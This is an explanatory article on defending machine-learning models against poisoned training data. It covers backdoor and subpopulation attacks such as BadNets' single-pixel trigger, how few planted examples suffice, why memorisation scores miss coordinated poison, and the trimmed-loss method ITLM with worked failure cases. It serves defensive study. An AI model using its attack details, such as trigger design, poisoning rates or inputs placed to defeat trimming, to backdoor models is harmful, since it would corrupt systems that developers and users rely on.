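# Robust and trimmed-loss training against poisoned data: ITLM, SEVER and anti-backdoor learning

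## What does it mean for a model to memorise planted examples?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model makes errors of the attacker's choosing. This is practical because developers gather large modern datasets from far more sources than they can check. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* that an attacker with a handful of Reddit accounts could have added text to the training set of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on web pages shared on Reddit.

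One family of defences changes the training procedure so that planted examples have no lasting effect, even though nobody has identified them beforehand. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) proposed iterative trimmed-loss minimisation (ITLM), and *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method of the same name. Both methods remove suspect examples and train again on the rest. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) introduced anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which sets a few suspect examples aside early on and later trains the model to stop fitting them. Each method depends on assumptions about how a planted example behaves during training, and so about what it means for a model to fit or memorise an example.

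### Loss, gradients and epochs

Take a classifier that sorts images into ten classes. Its behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. For an image x with label y, the per-example loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the current parameters fit that one example. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label y. A probability of 0.99 means a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 means a loss of about 4.6. Training searches for parameters that make the average over all n examples small:

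L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The per-example gradient is the list of slopes of one example's loss, one for each parameter. Moving the parameters in the opposite direction lowers that loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients, moves the parameters a short distance opposite to the average, then repeats with another batch. One full pass through the training set is an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs.

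Now let a share ε of the training set be planted. The average loss splits into two parts:

L(θ) = (1 − ε) · (average loss on genuine examples) + ε · (average loss on planted examples)

Li and colleagues describe ordinary training on such a set as learning two tasks at once, a clean task and a backdoor task. The formula does not identify which task each example belongs to, so training lowers the loss on both, and a flexible enough model can bring both losses close to zero. The model can therefore learn the planted examples without fitting the genuine ones worse, which is why an attack can succeed without any visible drop in accuracy.

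### What attackers want and how researchers measure it

Jagielski and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by the inputs on which the attacker wants errors. An availability attack is meant to cause errors on all inputs, so it shows up as a drop in clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered test data. A targeted attack is meant to cause errors on a few test inputs the attacker chose in advance. A backdoor attack causes errors only on inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small patch or a phrase. Its natural measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. A subpopulation attack causes errors on one natural group of inputs, such as people of a certain age in a face dataset, and needs no trigger at test time.

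For that last kind the measure is target damage, the fall in accuracy on the group:

target damage = Pr[poisoned model errs on x] − Pr[unpoisoned model errs on x], for x in the group

Collateral damage is the same difference for inputs outside the group, and the attacker wants to keep it near zero. Both measures use fresh test data, so an attack scores well only if it harms members of the group that the attacker never saw. The attack is a targeted attack when the group is a single input and an availability attack when the group includes every input.

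An attack can succeed with few planted examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, Jagielski and colleagues planted 126 examples in a training set of 25,000 images, a poisoning rate of about 0.5%. This raised the error on one subpopulation to 74%, while accuracy elsewhere stayed about the same.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) brought backdoors to the attention of deep-learning researchers in *BadNets*, with an experiment on recognising handwritten digits in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every genuine image. The attacker copied some training images, brightened that pixel, changed the label (from 7 to 2, for instance) and added the copies to the training set. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. Error on clean test images rose by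 at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell slightly, while the ASR was above 99.9% for every pair. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have accepted all 90 networks. Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker also ran the training, and in some cases they adjusted the training settings to make the attack work. The attacker does not have this advantage against the defences discussed below.

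### Feldman's memorisation score

The most widely used definition of memorisation comes from work that has nothing to do with attackers. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, wanted to explain why neural networks fit even the mislabelled and freakish examples in their training sets. He defined the memorisation score of example i, for a training algorithm A and a dataset S, as

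mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S without example i]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting values of the parameters. An ordinary picture of a cat scores near zero, because a model can learn to label it correctly from the other cats in the set. A frog labelled "truck" scores near one, because a model predicts "truck" for it only if that example was in the training set. Feldman treats a label as memorised when its score passes a fixed threshold, and suggests 0.5.

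Feldman's explanation for this memorisation is that natural data have a long tail of rare cases. A set of bird photographs may contain exactly one picture of some uncommon species, and a model that does not memorise it will probably get the whole species wrong. The picture might instead be a fluke that resembles nothing in the test data, in which case memorising it gains nothing. A single example is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so the best policy is to memorise both. He calculates that with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, whose sizes fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that does not fit them has an error rate roughly 7 percentage points above the best possible.

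Computing the score directly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by training a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and comparing the models trained with a given example to those trained without it. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random set of the same size. The high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual but valid pictures and plain mistakes, much as the theory predicts. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), still uses Feldman's account as the reference point and cites a further confirmation on text.

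### Why the score misses a planted group

Looking for high memorisation scores could find a lone mislabelled example, but it fails to find a backdoor with the usual number of planted examples.

Suppose 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images carry a trigger and the label "aeroplane", the 10% poisoning rate that Li and colleagues use in their main experiments. Take one of them, a triggered cat. A model trained on the full set calls it an aeroplane. Remove that one image and train again: 4,999 others still link the trigger to "aeroplane", and the model still calls the cat an aeroplane. Both probabilities in Feldman's formula are close to one, so the score is close to zero, as it would be for the most ordinary cat in the collection. The random subsets of Feldman and Zhang do not help either, since a random 70% of the data would still contain about 3,500 triggered images. Remove all 5,000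 together, though, and nothing in the training set connects the trigger with aeroplanes. The model goes back to seeing a cat with an odd mark on it. Measured for the group P as a whole,

Pr[h(x) = y, h trained on S] − Pr[h(x) = y, h trained on S without P]

comes out close to one.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a single triggered image contributes to a backdoor. The researchers put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave all of these the same label, and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The halves contained different numbers of triggered images by chance, so the researchers could plot g(k), the average strength with which a model favours the attacker's label on a triggered image outside its training set when k triggered images are inside it. The contribution of one more image is g(k +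 1) − g(k). With 1% planted, k was around 250 and each extra image still strengthened the backdoor. In an attack with 5% planted, k was around 1,250 and the curve was flat, so one more image contributed "essentially 0". The contribution became visible again only when they cut the subsets to 30% of the data.

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested the effect of removing most of the planted examples at once. In the 5% attack, the original model gave the true label to 12.9% of triggered test images. They then removed the 20% of the training set that their detection method rated most suspicious and trained a new model. It labelled 83.1% of triggered images correctly, almost the same as its accuracy on clean images, which was 83.4%, about three points lower than the original model's.

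### Odd examples and trigger rules

Suppose a training set contains a frog labelled "truck" and a cat labelled "aeroplane", and the cat image also contains a backdoor trigger. Both labels contradict their pictures, and the model ends up fitting both. The two examples differ in how much they affect the model's predictions on other images.

When a model memorises an unusual example, this mostly affects its predictions on that example and near-duplicates. Feldman and Zhang searched ImageNet for memorised training images that clearly changed the model's accuracy on some test image, and found 1,641 such pairs. They involved 1,462 test images, about 3% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on just one training image. A trigger, by contrast, teaches a rule that applies to any image. When Gu and colleagues trained networks to classify each digit carrying a trigger as the next digit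 up, they found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger. This suggests that the networks had learned a general detector rather than a list of exceptions. The rule can also cover triggers the model never saw in training. *Lilith* (2026) describes an attack that plants a single trigger in the training data and then activates the backdoor at test time with a whole family of others.

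A useful defence must handle both isolated odd examples and coordinated groups. Shen and Sanghavi tested ITLM on random labelling errors as well as backdoors. Diakonikolas and colleagues allow SEVER's adversary to replace any ε fraction of the data with arbitrary examples, which covers both cases. ABL is narrower because Li and colleagues designed it for triggers.

### Spare capacity: when a backdoor is possible at all

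Feldman's score describes one example in one dataset. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) instead ask how much room a learning problem leaves for a backdoor, whatever the examples are.

Their setting has two labels, +1 and −1. A true rule h* labels every input correctly and belongs to H, the class of rules the learner can choose from. The learner picks a rule with the fewest errors on the training set. The attacker has a patch function that inserts the trigger without changing the input's true label. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025), a thesis that restates the framework, illustrates this with a spam filter, where a spam message containing an odd invisible character is still spam. The attacker takes m spam messages, patches them, labels them "not spam" and adds them to the training set. The attack succeeds if two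 conditions hold. Some rule in H must fit the whole mixed set without error, and the learner must, with high probability and however many genuine examples it has, choose a rule that lets nearly all new patched spam through.

Manoj and Blum's key quantity is the memorisation capacity. The class H can memorise k irrelevant sets on top of h* if there are k separate, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, Xₖ such that, for every way of giving them labels b₁, …, bₖ, some rule ĥ in H meets two conditions:

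- ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, for each i from 1 to k;
- ĥ(x) = h*(x) with probability 1 when x comes from the genuine data.

The capacity is the largest such k. Loosely, it is the number of arbitrary extra facts a rule can memorise about inputs that never occur naturally while making no errors on those that do. It is at most the VC dimension of H, a standard measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

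Suppose the capacity is at least one for patched versions of the class that the attacker wants misclassified. Then H contains a rule that is correct on genuine data and gives the attacker's label to everything patched. This rule has zero error on the mixed training set, so the learner will choose this rule or another with zero error. The chosen rule fits m random patched examples, so by the same statistical argument that makes ordinary learning work, it will also give the attacker's label to nearly all new ones. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k different triggers at once, each with its own output.

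Suppose instead that the capacity is zero. The true rule gives patched inputs their correct label, so H must lack a rule that gives them the attacker's label and stays correct on genuine data. Any rule in H that always follows the trigger therefore gets some genuine inputs wrong, and with enough genuine examples those mistakes appear as training errors. Manoj and Blum prove that no attack can then meet their conditions for success.

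A linear classifier shows both cases. Let each input have three coordinates, with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₃ equal to 0 in all genuine data, and let the true label be the sign of x₁. The attacker's trigger sets x₃ to 1, and the attacker's label is +1. Consider the rule "sign of x₁ + 2x₃". On genuine inputs 2x₃ is 0, so the rule is always correct. On a triggered input the sum is at least −1 + 2 = 1, so the answer is always +1. Because x₃ is always 0 in genuine data, the attacker can choose its weight without changing any prediction on those data. If x₃ varied freely among genuine inputs, the same weight of 2 would mislabel some of them. In general, when genuine data occupy only s of d dimensions, the capacity of linear classifiers is at least d − s. Manoj and Blum add that the attacker need not know which directions are unused, because a random one will usually work when d is large enough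 compared with s. The always-dark corner pixel in the digit experiment corresponds to x₃, though a neural network is not a linear rule.

*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) gives some experimental support for the idea that a backdoor needs spare capacity. It lists the seven training examples that most influenced a classifier's answer for a chosen test image. Many of the seven carried the trigger when the limit on the classifier's complexity was loose, but not when it was tight. These are only illustrations on single test images.

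The theorem has a consequence that defenders can easily miss. The number of planted examples that suffices grows in proportion to

(VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / r

where r is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker will tolerate failure and δ is the chance that the attack fails altogether. The size of the genuine dataset does not appear. If 500 planted examples are enough among 50,000, where they make up 1%, then for the same class of rules they are enough among 5 million, where they make up 0.01%. The attacker needs enough planted examples, and the share can be tiny. Jagielski and colleagues wrote in 2020 that backdoor attacks require control of a fairly large part of the data, such as 10% or 20%. Li and colleagues found otherwise a year later: on CIFAR-10, four of the six attacks they compared reached an ASR of nearly 100% with 0.5% planted, or 250 images, and some still worked with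 50 or 100. As a forecast for neural networks the formula is very loose, because their VC dimension is enormous and it would call for far more planted examples than these. Its value is in showing which quantities matter. Experiments on how few documents poison a language model bear on the same point.

### Why filter?

Manoj and Blum's attack works because the learner accepts any rule that fits the training set. A defender could discard the planted examples or try to learn safely with them still present. Manoj and Blum show that, under certain conditions, these are nearly the same problem.

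They measure safety by robust loss, the share of examples that a rule gets wrong when an opponent may apply the worst available patch to each. In one direction, suppose that at most a third of the training set is planted, and that a filter keeps almost all the genuine examples and leaves a set on which some rule has low robust loss. Minimising the robust loss on that set then yields a rule that also resists backdoors on new data. In the other direction, a learner that works when the planted share is 2a, where a is at most one sixth, can be used to build a filter for training sets with a planted share of a. Intuitively, once the learner has produced a trustworthy rule, the filter can discard the examples whose labels disagree with it. The equivalence is only approximate because the filter handles half the planted share that the learner does.

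The theorem holds only under demanding conditions: the learner must know in advance which patches are possible, there must be plenty of genuine examples, and the robust loss class must have finite VC dimension, so that it can be learned from a finite sample. The two problems are equally hard to compute only if the robust loss can be minimised efficiently, and Manoj and Blum note that this may be intractable. ITLM, SEVER and ABL start without a list of possible triggers, and their main use against backdoors is in neural networks, where nobody has verified these conditions. The theorem is still a decent reason to filter, because it suggests that a robust learner would have to solve the filtering problem anyway, at least indirectly, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular filter finds the right examples.

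ITLM, SEVER and ABL each use a different sign to recognise planted examples. ITLM (Shen and Sanghavi) flags examples with a high loss under the current model. SEVER (Diakonikolas and colleagues) flags those with large gradients that point in a direction shared with other suspected examples. ABL (Li and colleagues) flags those whose loss falls very early in training.

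## How does trimmed-loss training (ITLM) work?

ITLM extends an older statistical method, least trimmed squares, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984 for fitting lines to data that contain gross errors. Ordinary least squares chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the gap between an observed value and the line's prediction. Because of the squaring, one wild observation can outweigh all the others and drag the line towards itself. Rousseeuw's method sorts the squared residuals from smallest to largest and adds up only the first h of them:

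minimise over θ: r²₍₁₎ + r²₍₂₎ + … + r²₍ₕ₎

The n − h worst-fitted observations then have no influence on the line. A typical h is 75% of n, which protects the fit against up to 25% outliers, as *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026) explains. The breakdown point measures this resistance as the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. It is 0% for ordinary least squares and 50% for least trimmed squares, according to *Non-asymptotic analysis of the performance of the penalized least trimmed squares* (2025).

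Shen and Sanghavi keep the trimming and replace the squared residual with any per-example loss. If α is the fraction of examples to keep, their trimmed-loss estimator is the θ that solves

min over θ, min over S: Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over i in S

where S can be any set of αn examples, rounded down. Each half of the problem is easy alone. For a fixed θ, the best S consists of the αn examples with the lowest loss. For a fixed S, finding θ is ordinary training. The difficulty is that the right examples depend on the parameters and the right parameters depend on the examples.

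An exact method could try every possible S. For least trimmed squares, that means one ordinary fit per subset, as *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) points out. Keeping four of five points takes five fits, but keeping 40 of 50 takes about ten billion. Faster searches exist, but the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to be fast on every instance. In *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares*, Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026) report that earlier exact solvers of one common type could handle up to roughly 100 observations and 10 features. Their own solver came within 1% of the optimum in a minute on 5,000 observations with 20 features. An image classifier has tens of thousands of training examples and millions of parameters, so Shen and Sanghavi use an approximation.

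### The loop

ITLM alternates between the two easy halves:

1. Train a model on all n examples to obtain θ₀.
2. Compute the loss of every example under the current model, and keep the αn examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train on the kept examples to obtain the next model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of rounds.

Step 2 ranks the whole training set each time, so an example that the loop drops in one round can return in the next. If step 3 finds the best possible fit to the kept examples, neither step can raise the trimmed loss, and the loss falls until the kept set stops changing. The loop may stop at a local minimum, where neither step helps even though a better combination of model and subset exists. The statistical guarantees of least trimmed squares apply to the global minimum, and Meng and colleagues warn that a worse solution may not have them.

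In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) designed TRIM, a defence for linear regression that runs the same loop. TRIM starts from a random subset instead of a fit to all the data, and stops when the loss on the kept set no longer changes. They proved that this always happens after a finite number of rounds, and in their experiments it took a few dozen at most. In later work on subpopulation attacks, which TRIM often failed to stop, Jagielski and colleagues extended it to any model and loss. They regard the extended version as equivalent to ITLM.

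### Five points, one of them planted

A model with one parameter, y = θx, can show the loop both succeeding and failing. The data are four genuine points, (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8), which lie exactly on the line y = 2x, and one planted point. The loop keeps four of the five points. The least-squares fit is θ = Σxy / Σx².

With the planted point at (5, 0), the first fit is 60/55 = 1.09. With the planted point at (10, 0), it is 60/130 = 0.46. These are the squared residuals under each first fit:

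| Point | Planted point at (5, 0), θ = 1.09 | Planted point at (10, 0), θ = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| (2, 4) | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| (3, 6) | 7.4 | 21.3 |
| (4, 8) | 13.2 | 37.9 |
| Planted | 29.8 | 21.3 |

In the first case, the planted point has the largest loss, so the loop drops it, refits to the four genuine points and arrives at θ = 2, where it stays.

In the second case, the genuine point (4, 8) has the largest loss, so the loop drops it and refits to the other four points, which gives θ = 28/114 ≈ 0.25. Under this fit, the planted point's loss falls to 6.0 and the loss of (4, 8) rises to 49.2, so the next round drops (4, 8) again and the fit stops changing. The trimmed estimate is worse than the untrimmed one.

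The trimmed-loss estimator still gives the right line when the planted point is at (10, 0). Dropping that point and setting θ = 2 gives a trimmed loss of zero, whereas the loop's final answer has a trimmed loss of 49.1. Trying all five subsets would have found the right line, but the loop misses it because its first fit is too far off. If the planted point is at (a, 0), its residual is aθ and the residual of (4, 8) is 8 − 4θ, so the loop drops the planted point only when θ is above 8/(a + 4). The first fit, θ = 60/(30 + a²), is above this threshold when a is below 7.5 and falls below it when a is larger.

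A random start changes TRIM's chance of reaching θ = 2 but doesn't guarantee it. With the planted point at (10, 0), only one of the five possible starting subsets leads to θ = 2, the one that leaves out the planted point. With the planted point at (5, 0), four of the five do.

### What the convergence theorem promises

The planted point at (10, 0) has great leverage because its input is large. It enters the fit with weight x² = 100, while the four genuine points together have weight 30. Shen and Sanghavi exclude such attacks from their main theorem. They assume that the attacker changes only outputs, though at will, and that the features are regular, which means roughly that every sufficiently large subset of the examples determines all the parameters about equally well, so no small group has outsized leverage. They also require α to be smaller than α*, the true share of genuine examples.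 If α were larger, the loop would have to keep some planted examples in every round, however good the model was.

Under these conditions, and with α* above some threshold, the theorem for linear models bounds the error after each round. Let θ* be the true parameters and σ the size of the ordinary random noise in the outputs. With high probability,

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖ ≤ κₜ · ‖θₜ − θ*‖ + c₁ · √κₜ · σ + c₂ · (ξₜ/n) · σ

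Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and ξₜ/n shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The contraction factor κₜ is at most 1/2 when the attacker chooses the outputs freely, so without noise each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, and ten rounds cut it by a factor of about a thousand. When the bad outputs are random, κₜ shrinks as the estimate improves, so convergence is even faster.

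The proof shows where κₜ comes from:

κₜ = 2√2 · ψ⁺(bₜ) / ψ⁻(αn)

where bₜ is the number of planted examples that the loop has kept. For a model as simple as y = θx, ψ⁺(b) is the largest possible sum of x² over b examples, and ψ⁻(αn) is the smallest possible sum over αn examples. The ratio therefore compares the greatest leverage that the surviving planted examples could have with the least leverage of a whole kept set. In the five-point example it is 100/30 for the planted point at (10, 0), which makes κ about 9.4. For (5, 0) it is 25/30, which makes κ about 2.4. Both exceed 1, so the theorem promises nothing in either case, and the loop's success with (5, 0) goes beyond what the theory covers.

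The theorem tolerates the most poisoning when all inputs have the same size. In that case, by the same formula, κ ≤ 1/2 requires that the surviving planted examples make up no more than about 18% of the kept set. If all the planted examples might survive, genuine examples have to make up at least about 85% of the training set.

When the genuine outputs are noisy, ITLM's error stops shrinking at a floor. The middle term of the bound, c₁√κₜσ, does not depend on n, so collecting more data does not remove it. Statisticians call an estimator inconsistent when it fails to approach the true value as the dataset grows, and Shen and Sanghavi confirmed in simulations that ITLM behaves this way. They fitted 100 parameters to data with random bad outputs. At σ = 1, more data kept improving a model fitted only to the genuine examples but did not keep improving ITLM. At σ = 0.1, the two performed similarly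 up to about 25,000 examples. The floor exists because a bad output that happens to land near the true line has a lower loss than a genuine output with an unlucky amount of noise. The loop therefore keeps the bad output and drops the genuine one, and a larger dataset contains more of both.

In *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022) proved a tighter bound for a slightly modified loop, which first discards the examples with the most extreme outputs. For linear regression with a share ε of corrupted outputs, their error bound is of order σ · ε · log(1/ε), whereas the earlier bound was of order σ. At ε = 1%, the factor ε · log(1/ε) is about 0.05. No method can guarantee an error below order σε against such an attacker, so the new bound is within a factor of log(1/ε) of the best possible. They proved similar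 results for models of counts and of repeated yes-or-no trials.

They also dealt with corrupted inputs, the weakness that (10, 0) exploits. They filter out abnormal inputs before the loop starts, and their proof assumes that we know in advance how the genuine inputs vary together. TRIM has a guarantee that doesn't require this knowledge. Let ρ be the number of planted examples divided by the number of genuine ones. Jagielski and colleagues proved for linear regression that, at the global minimum of the trimmed loss, the model's mean squared error on at least a share 1 − ρ of the genuine examples is at most 1/(1 − ρ) times the training loss of a model trained without the planted data. At ρ = 0.2 that factor is 1.25. The guarantee doesn't cover a local minimum such as θ = 0.25, but TRIM still did well in tests on data about drug doses, loans and house prices. Its error was typically within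 1% of the unpoisoned model's, against attacks that multiplied the error of undefended models by as much as 155. The attackers in those tests had to keep every input within the range of the genuine data, which rules out points like (10, 0).

Another of Shen and Sanghavi's theorems concerns bad examples that follow a rule of their own, as those in a backdoor attack do. They model the data as a mixture of several linear rules. If α is smaller than the share of examples that follow one of these rules, the loop converges to that rule, provided that the first fit is close enough to it compared with its distance from the others.

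Most recent applications of trimming are regressions of the kind the theory describes. *Robust Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics via Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) reconstructs the equations of a physical system from contaminated measurements. It runs the trimming loop until the kept set stops changing, then fits a sparse equation to that set. *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026) gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, instead of keeping or discarding it outright, and optimises the weights together with the model. In its demonstration, a linear classifier learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones using 2,000 training labels, 1% of which were wrong. With room to discard 5% of the data, the method gave every mislabelled example a weight of zero and reached 98.4% accuracy on test images.

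### Restarts and early stopping in neural networks

Shen and Sanghavi's theorems apply to a neural network only if every layer except the last stays fixed during training. If all layers are trained, the network can fit planted and genuine examples alike. The trimmed loss can then fall close to zero whichever examples the loop keeps, so finding its global minimum no longer separates planted examples from genuine ones.

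ITLM relies instead on the order in which a network learns. Shen and Sanghavi trained networks on tainted data and measured after every epoch how accurate they were on the good and the bad training examples. They did this for random label errors, systematic label errors, a backdoor, and an image generator whose training set contained pictures of the wrong kind. In all four settings the network was more accurate on the good examples early on. (Li and colleagues later reported the opposite for backdoor attacks, which is the observation that ABL depends on.)

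Shen and Sanghavi make two changes to the loop to exploit this head start. First, they stop training early in the initial rounds, before the network has had time to fit the bad examples, so that those examples still have high losses when the loop ranks them. Only the final rounds run to completion. Second, they restart the network from random parameters in every round. A network that kept its parameters would also keep whatever it had learned from planted examples, and would go on giving them a low loss. Restarting makes the loop less likely to get stuck as it did at θ = 0.25.

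ITLM takes extra computing time because every round is a new training run. For label errors on CIFAR-10, Shen and Sanghavi used four shortened rounds followed by four full ones.

### Results with wrong labels

They tested the method on two kinds of label error. Random errors replace a label with any other, with equal probability. Systematic errors give all the mislabelled examples of one class the same wrong label, which misleads a classifier more because the errors agree with one another. In the main experiments they set α five percentage points below the true share of correct labels. The CIFAR-10 results, as percentages of test images classified correctly, were:

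| Type of error | Correct labels | Ordinary training | ITLM | Training on correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 60% | 62.0 | 81.0 | 90.1 |
| Systematic | 70% | 73.5 | 87.1 | 90.7 |
| Systematic | 80% | 80.2 | 89.3 | 91.3 |
| Systematic | 90% | 86.6 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| Random | 30% | 49.6 | 64.7 | 85.8 |
| Random | 50% | 64.7 | 82.5 | 89.3 |
| Random | 70% | 73.6 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
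| Random | 90% | 86.1 | 90.3 | 91.7 |

ITLM recovers most of the accuracy lost to wrong labels when at least half of the labels are correct, but less than half of it when only 30% are. It does this without trusted examples, meaning examples known in advance to be correct. A competing method, MentorNet, learns how much weight to give each training example. With 40% of the labels wrong, ITLM reached 86.1% accuracy, while MentorNet reached 77.6% without trusted examples and 88.7% with 5,000 of them.

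The second dataset was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, cut down to 5% of its size to make the task harder. Here Shen and Sanghavi also varied α, which shows what a wrong guess costs:

| Type of error | Correct labels | Ordinary training | α 5 points low | α 10 points low | α 15 points low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 60% | 66.7 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 79.8 |
| Systematic | 70% | 80.7 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 88.0 |
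| Systematic | 80% | 89.9 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 89.1 |
| Systematic | 90% | 92.4 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 |
| Random | 30% | 80.9 | 84.5 | 80.4 | 68.0 |
| Random | 50% | 88.6 | 90.2 | 89.1 | 86.2 |
| Random | 70% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 88.4 |
| Random | 90% | 92.5 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 90.3 |

When 90% of the labels are correct, ITLM can improve accuracy only a little, and setting α 15 points too low reduces it by about two points compared with ordinary training. The worst result is on the dataset with 30% correct labels, where an α of 15% leaves about 450 of the 3,000 images and accuracy falls to 68.0%, compared with 80.9% for ordinary training. Shen and Sanghavi describe ITLM as not very sensitive to a wrong α, especially on cleaner data. That is fair for errors of five or ten points in most rows, but a defender who trims heavily to be safe may lose more accuracy than the bad labels would have taken away.

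Trimming removes the examples the current model fits worst, and the genuine examples among them are the rare and difficult ones. A similar problem occurs when reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs, where trimming is meant to ignore passing people and shadows but can also discard fine detail. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) uses an extra assumption about what outliers look like to keep fine detail in the training data. ITLM has no comparable information about its examples.

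On MNIST with 40% systematic errors, repeating the loop raised accuracy from 74.3% after one round to 85.0% after five. A single round is still a useful simplification for theorists. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) studies a procedure that fits a classifier to partly mislabelled data, discards every example the classifier gets wrong, and refits once.

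A defender has to choose α without knowing how much of the data is bad. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, criticised the original tests of TRIM for supplying the true number of planted examples. They ran TRIM on three datasets with 4% planted examples, using guesses from 0 to 10%. Guessing too low left planted examples in place, guessing too high removed useful genuine ones, and both raised the test error. Their variant, iTrim, runs TRIM repeatedly to find the best guess. Shen and Sanghavi suggest choosing α by cross-validation, comparing accuracy on held-out data. This makes sense for label errors, which lower accuracy, but not for backdoors, which barely change it.

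The loop can go wrong in a neural network much as it did with five points. Shen and Sanghavi mixed handwritten digits with pictures of clothing and trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The loop kept the training images with the lowest discriminator loss. When 70% of the images were digits, the share of digits in the selection rose to 97% over five rounds. With 60% digits, the loop began to filter out the digits and keep the clothing, because the early models fitted the clothing better and each round reinforced the mistake.

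### The backdoor test

To create a backdoor attack, Shen and Sanghavi put a small X-shaped or L-shaped mark on CIFAR-10 images from one class and labeled them as another. The planted images amounted to 5% of the target class, or about 250 images in a training set of 50,000. They ran ITLM for four rounds with early stopping and one full round. With α = 0.98, it discarded about 1,000 images per round, four times the number planted.

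| Original class → attacker's label | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, ITLM | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, ITLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 97.5 | 0.1 |
| 9 → 4 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 96.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 → 0 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 98.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 → 8 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 97.9 | 1.2 |

The backdoor almost disappeared in each case, and clean accuracy fell by at most about half a percentage point. Results were poor without early stopping, which fits the explanation above that a fully trained network has already learned the trigger and so has a low loss on the planted images.

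The evidence is strong for the attack tested, but narrow. All four rows use the same kind of visible mark at the same low poisoning rate, with an α that left ample room to discard the planted images. The convergence theorem does not extend the result to other attacks, because a trigger alters the input as well as the label. ITLM's success against those attacks depends on whether the planted images still have a high loss when the loop ranks them.

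*Choosing the Sample with Lowest Loss makes SGD Robust* (Shah, Wu and Sanghavi, 2020) describes a variant that selects examples at every training step, which avoids retraining in rounds. Each step draws k examples at random and updates the model only on the one with the lowest loss. *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) continues this line of work. The variant's effect depends heavily on whether planted examples have high or low losses. If 10% of the examples are planted, k = 2, and the planted examples have the highest losses in the dataset, a step uses one only when both draws are planted, which happens 1% of the time. If they have the lowest losses, one planted draw is enough, so the rate is 19%, nearly twice the 10% rate in ordinary training.

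## How does SEVER find harmful examples from their gradients?

Loss trimming kept the planted point at (10, 0) because that point had pulled the line so far towards itself that a genuine point fitted worse. The planted point still had more influence on the line than any other, and this influence is visible in its gradient. Diakonikolas and colleagues designed SEVER to remove examples according to this influence. SEVER trains a model in the ordinary way, then uses each example's gradient to measure how hard, and in which direction, the example pulls on the trained parameters.

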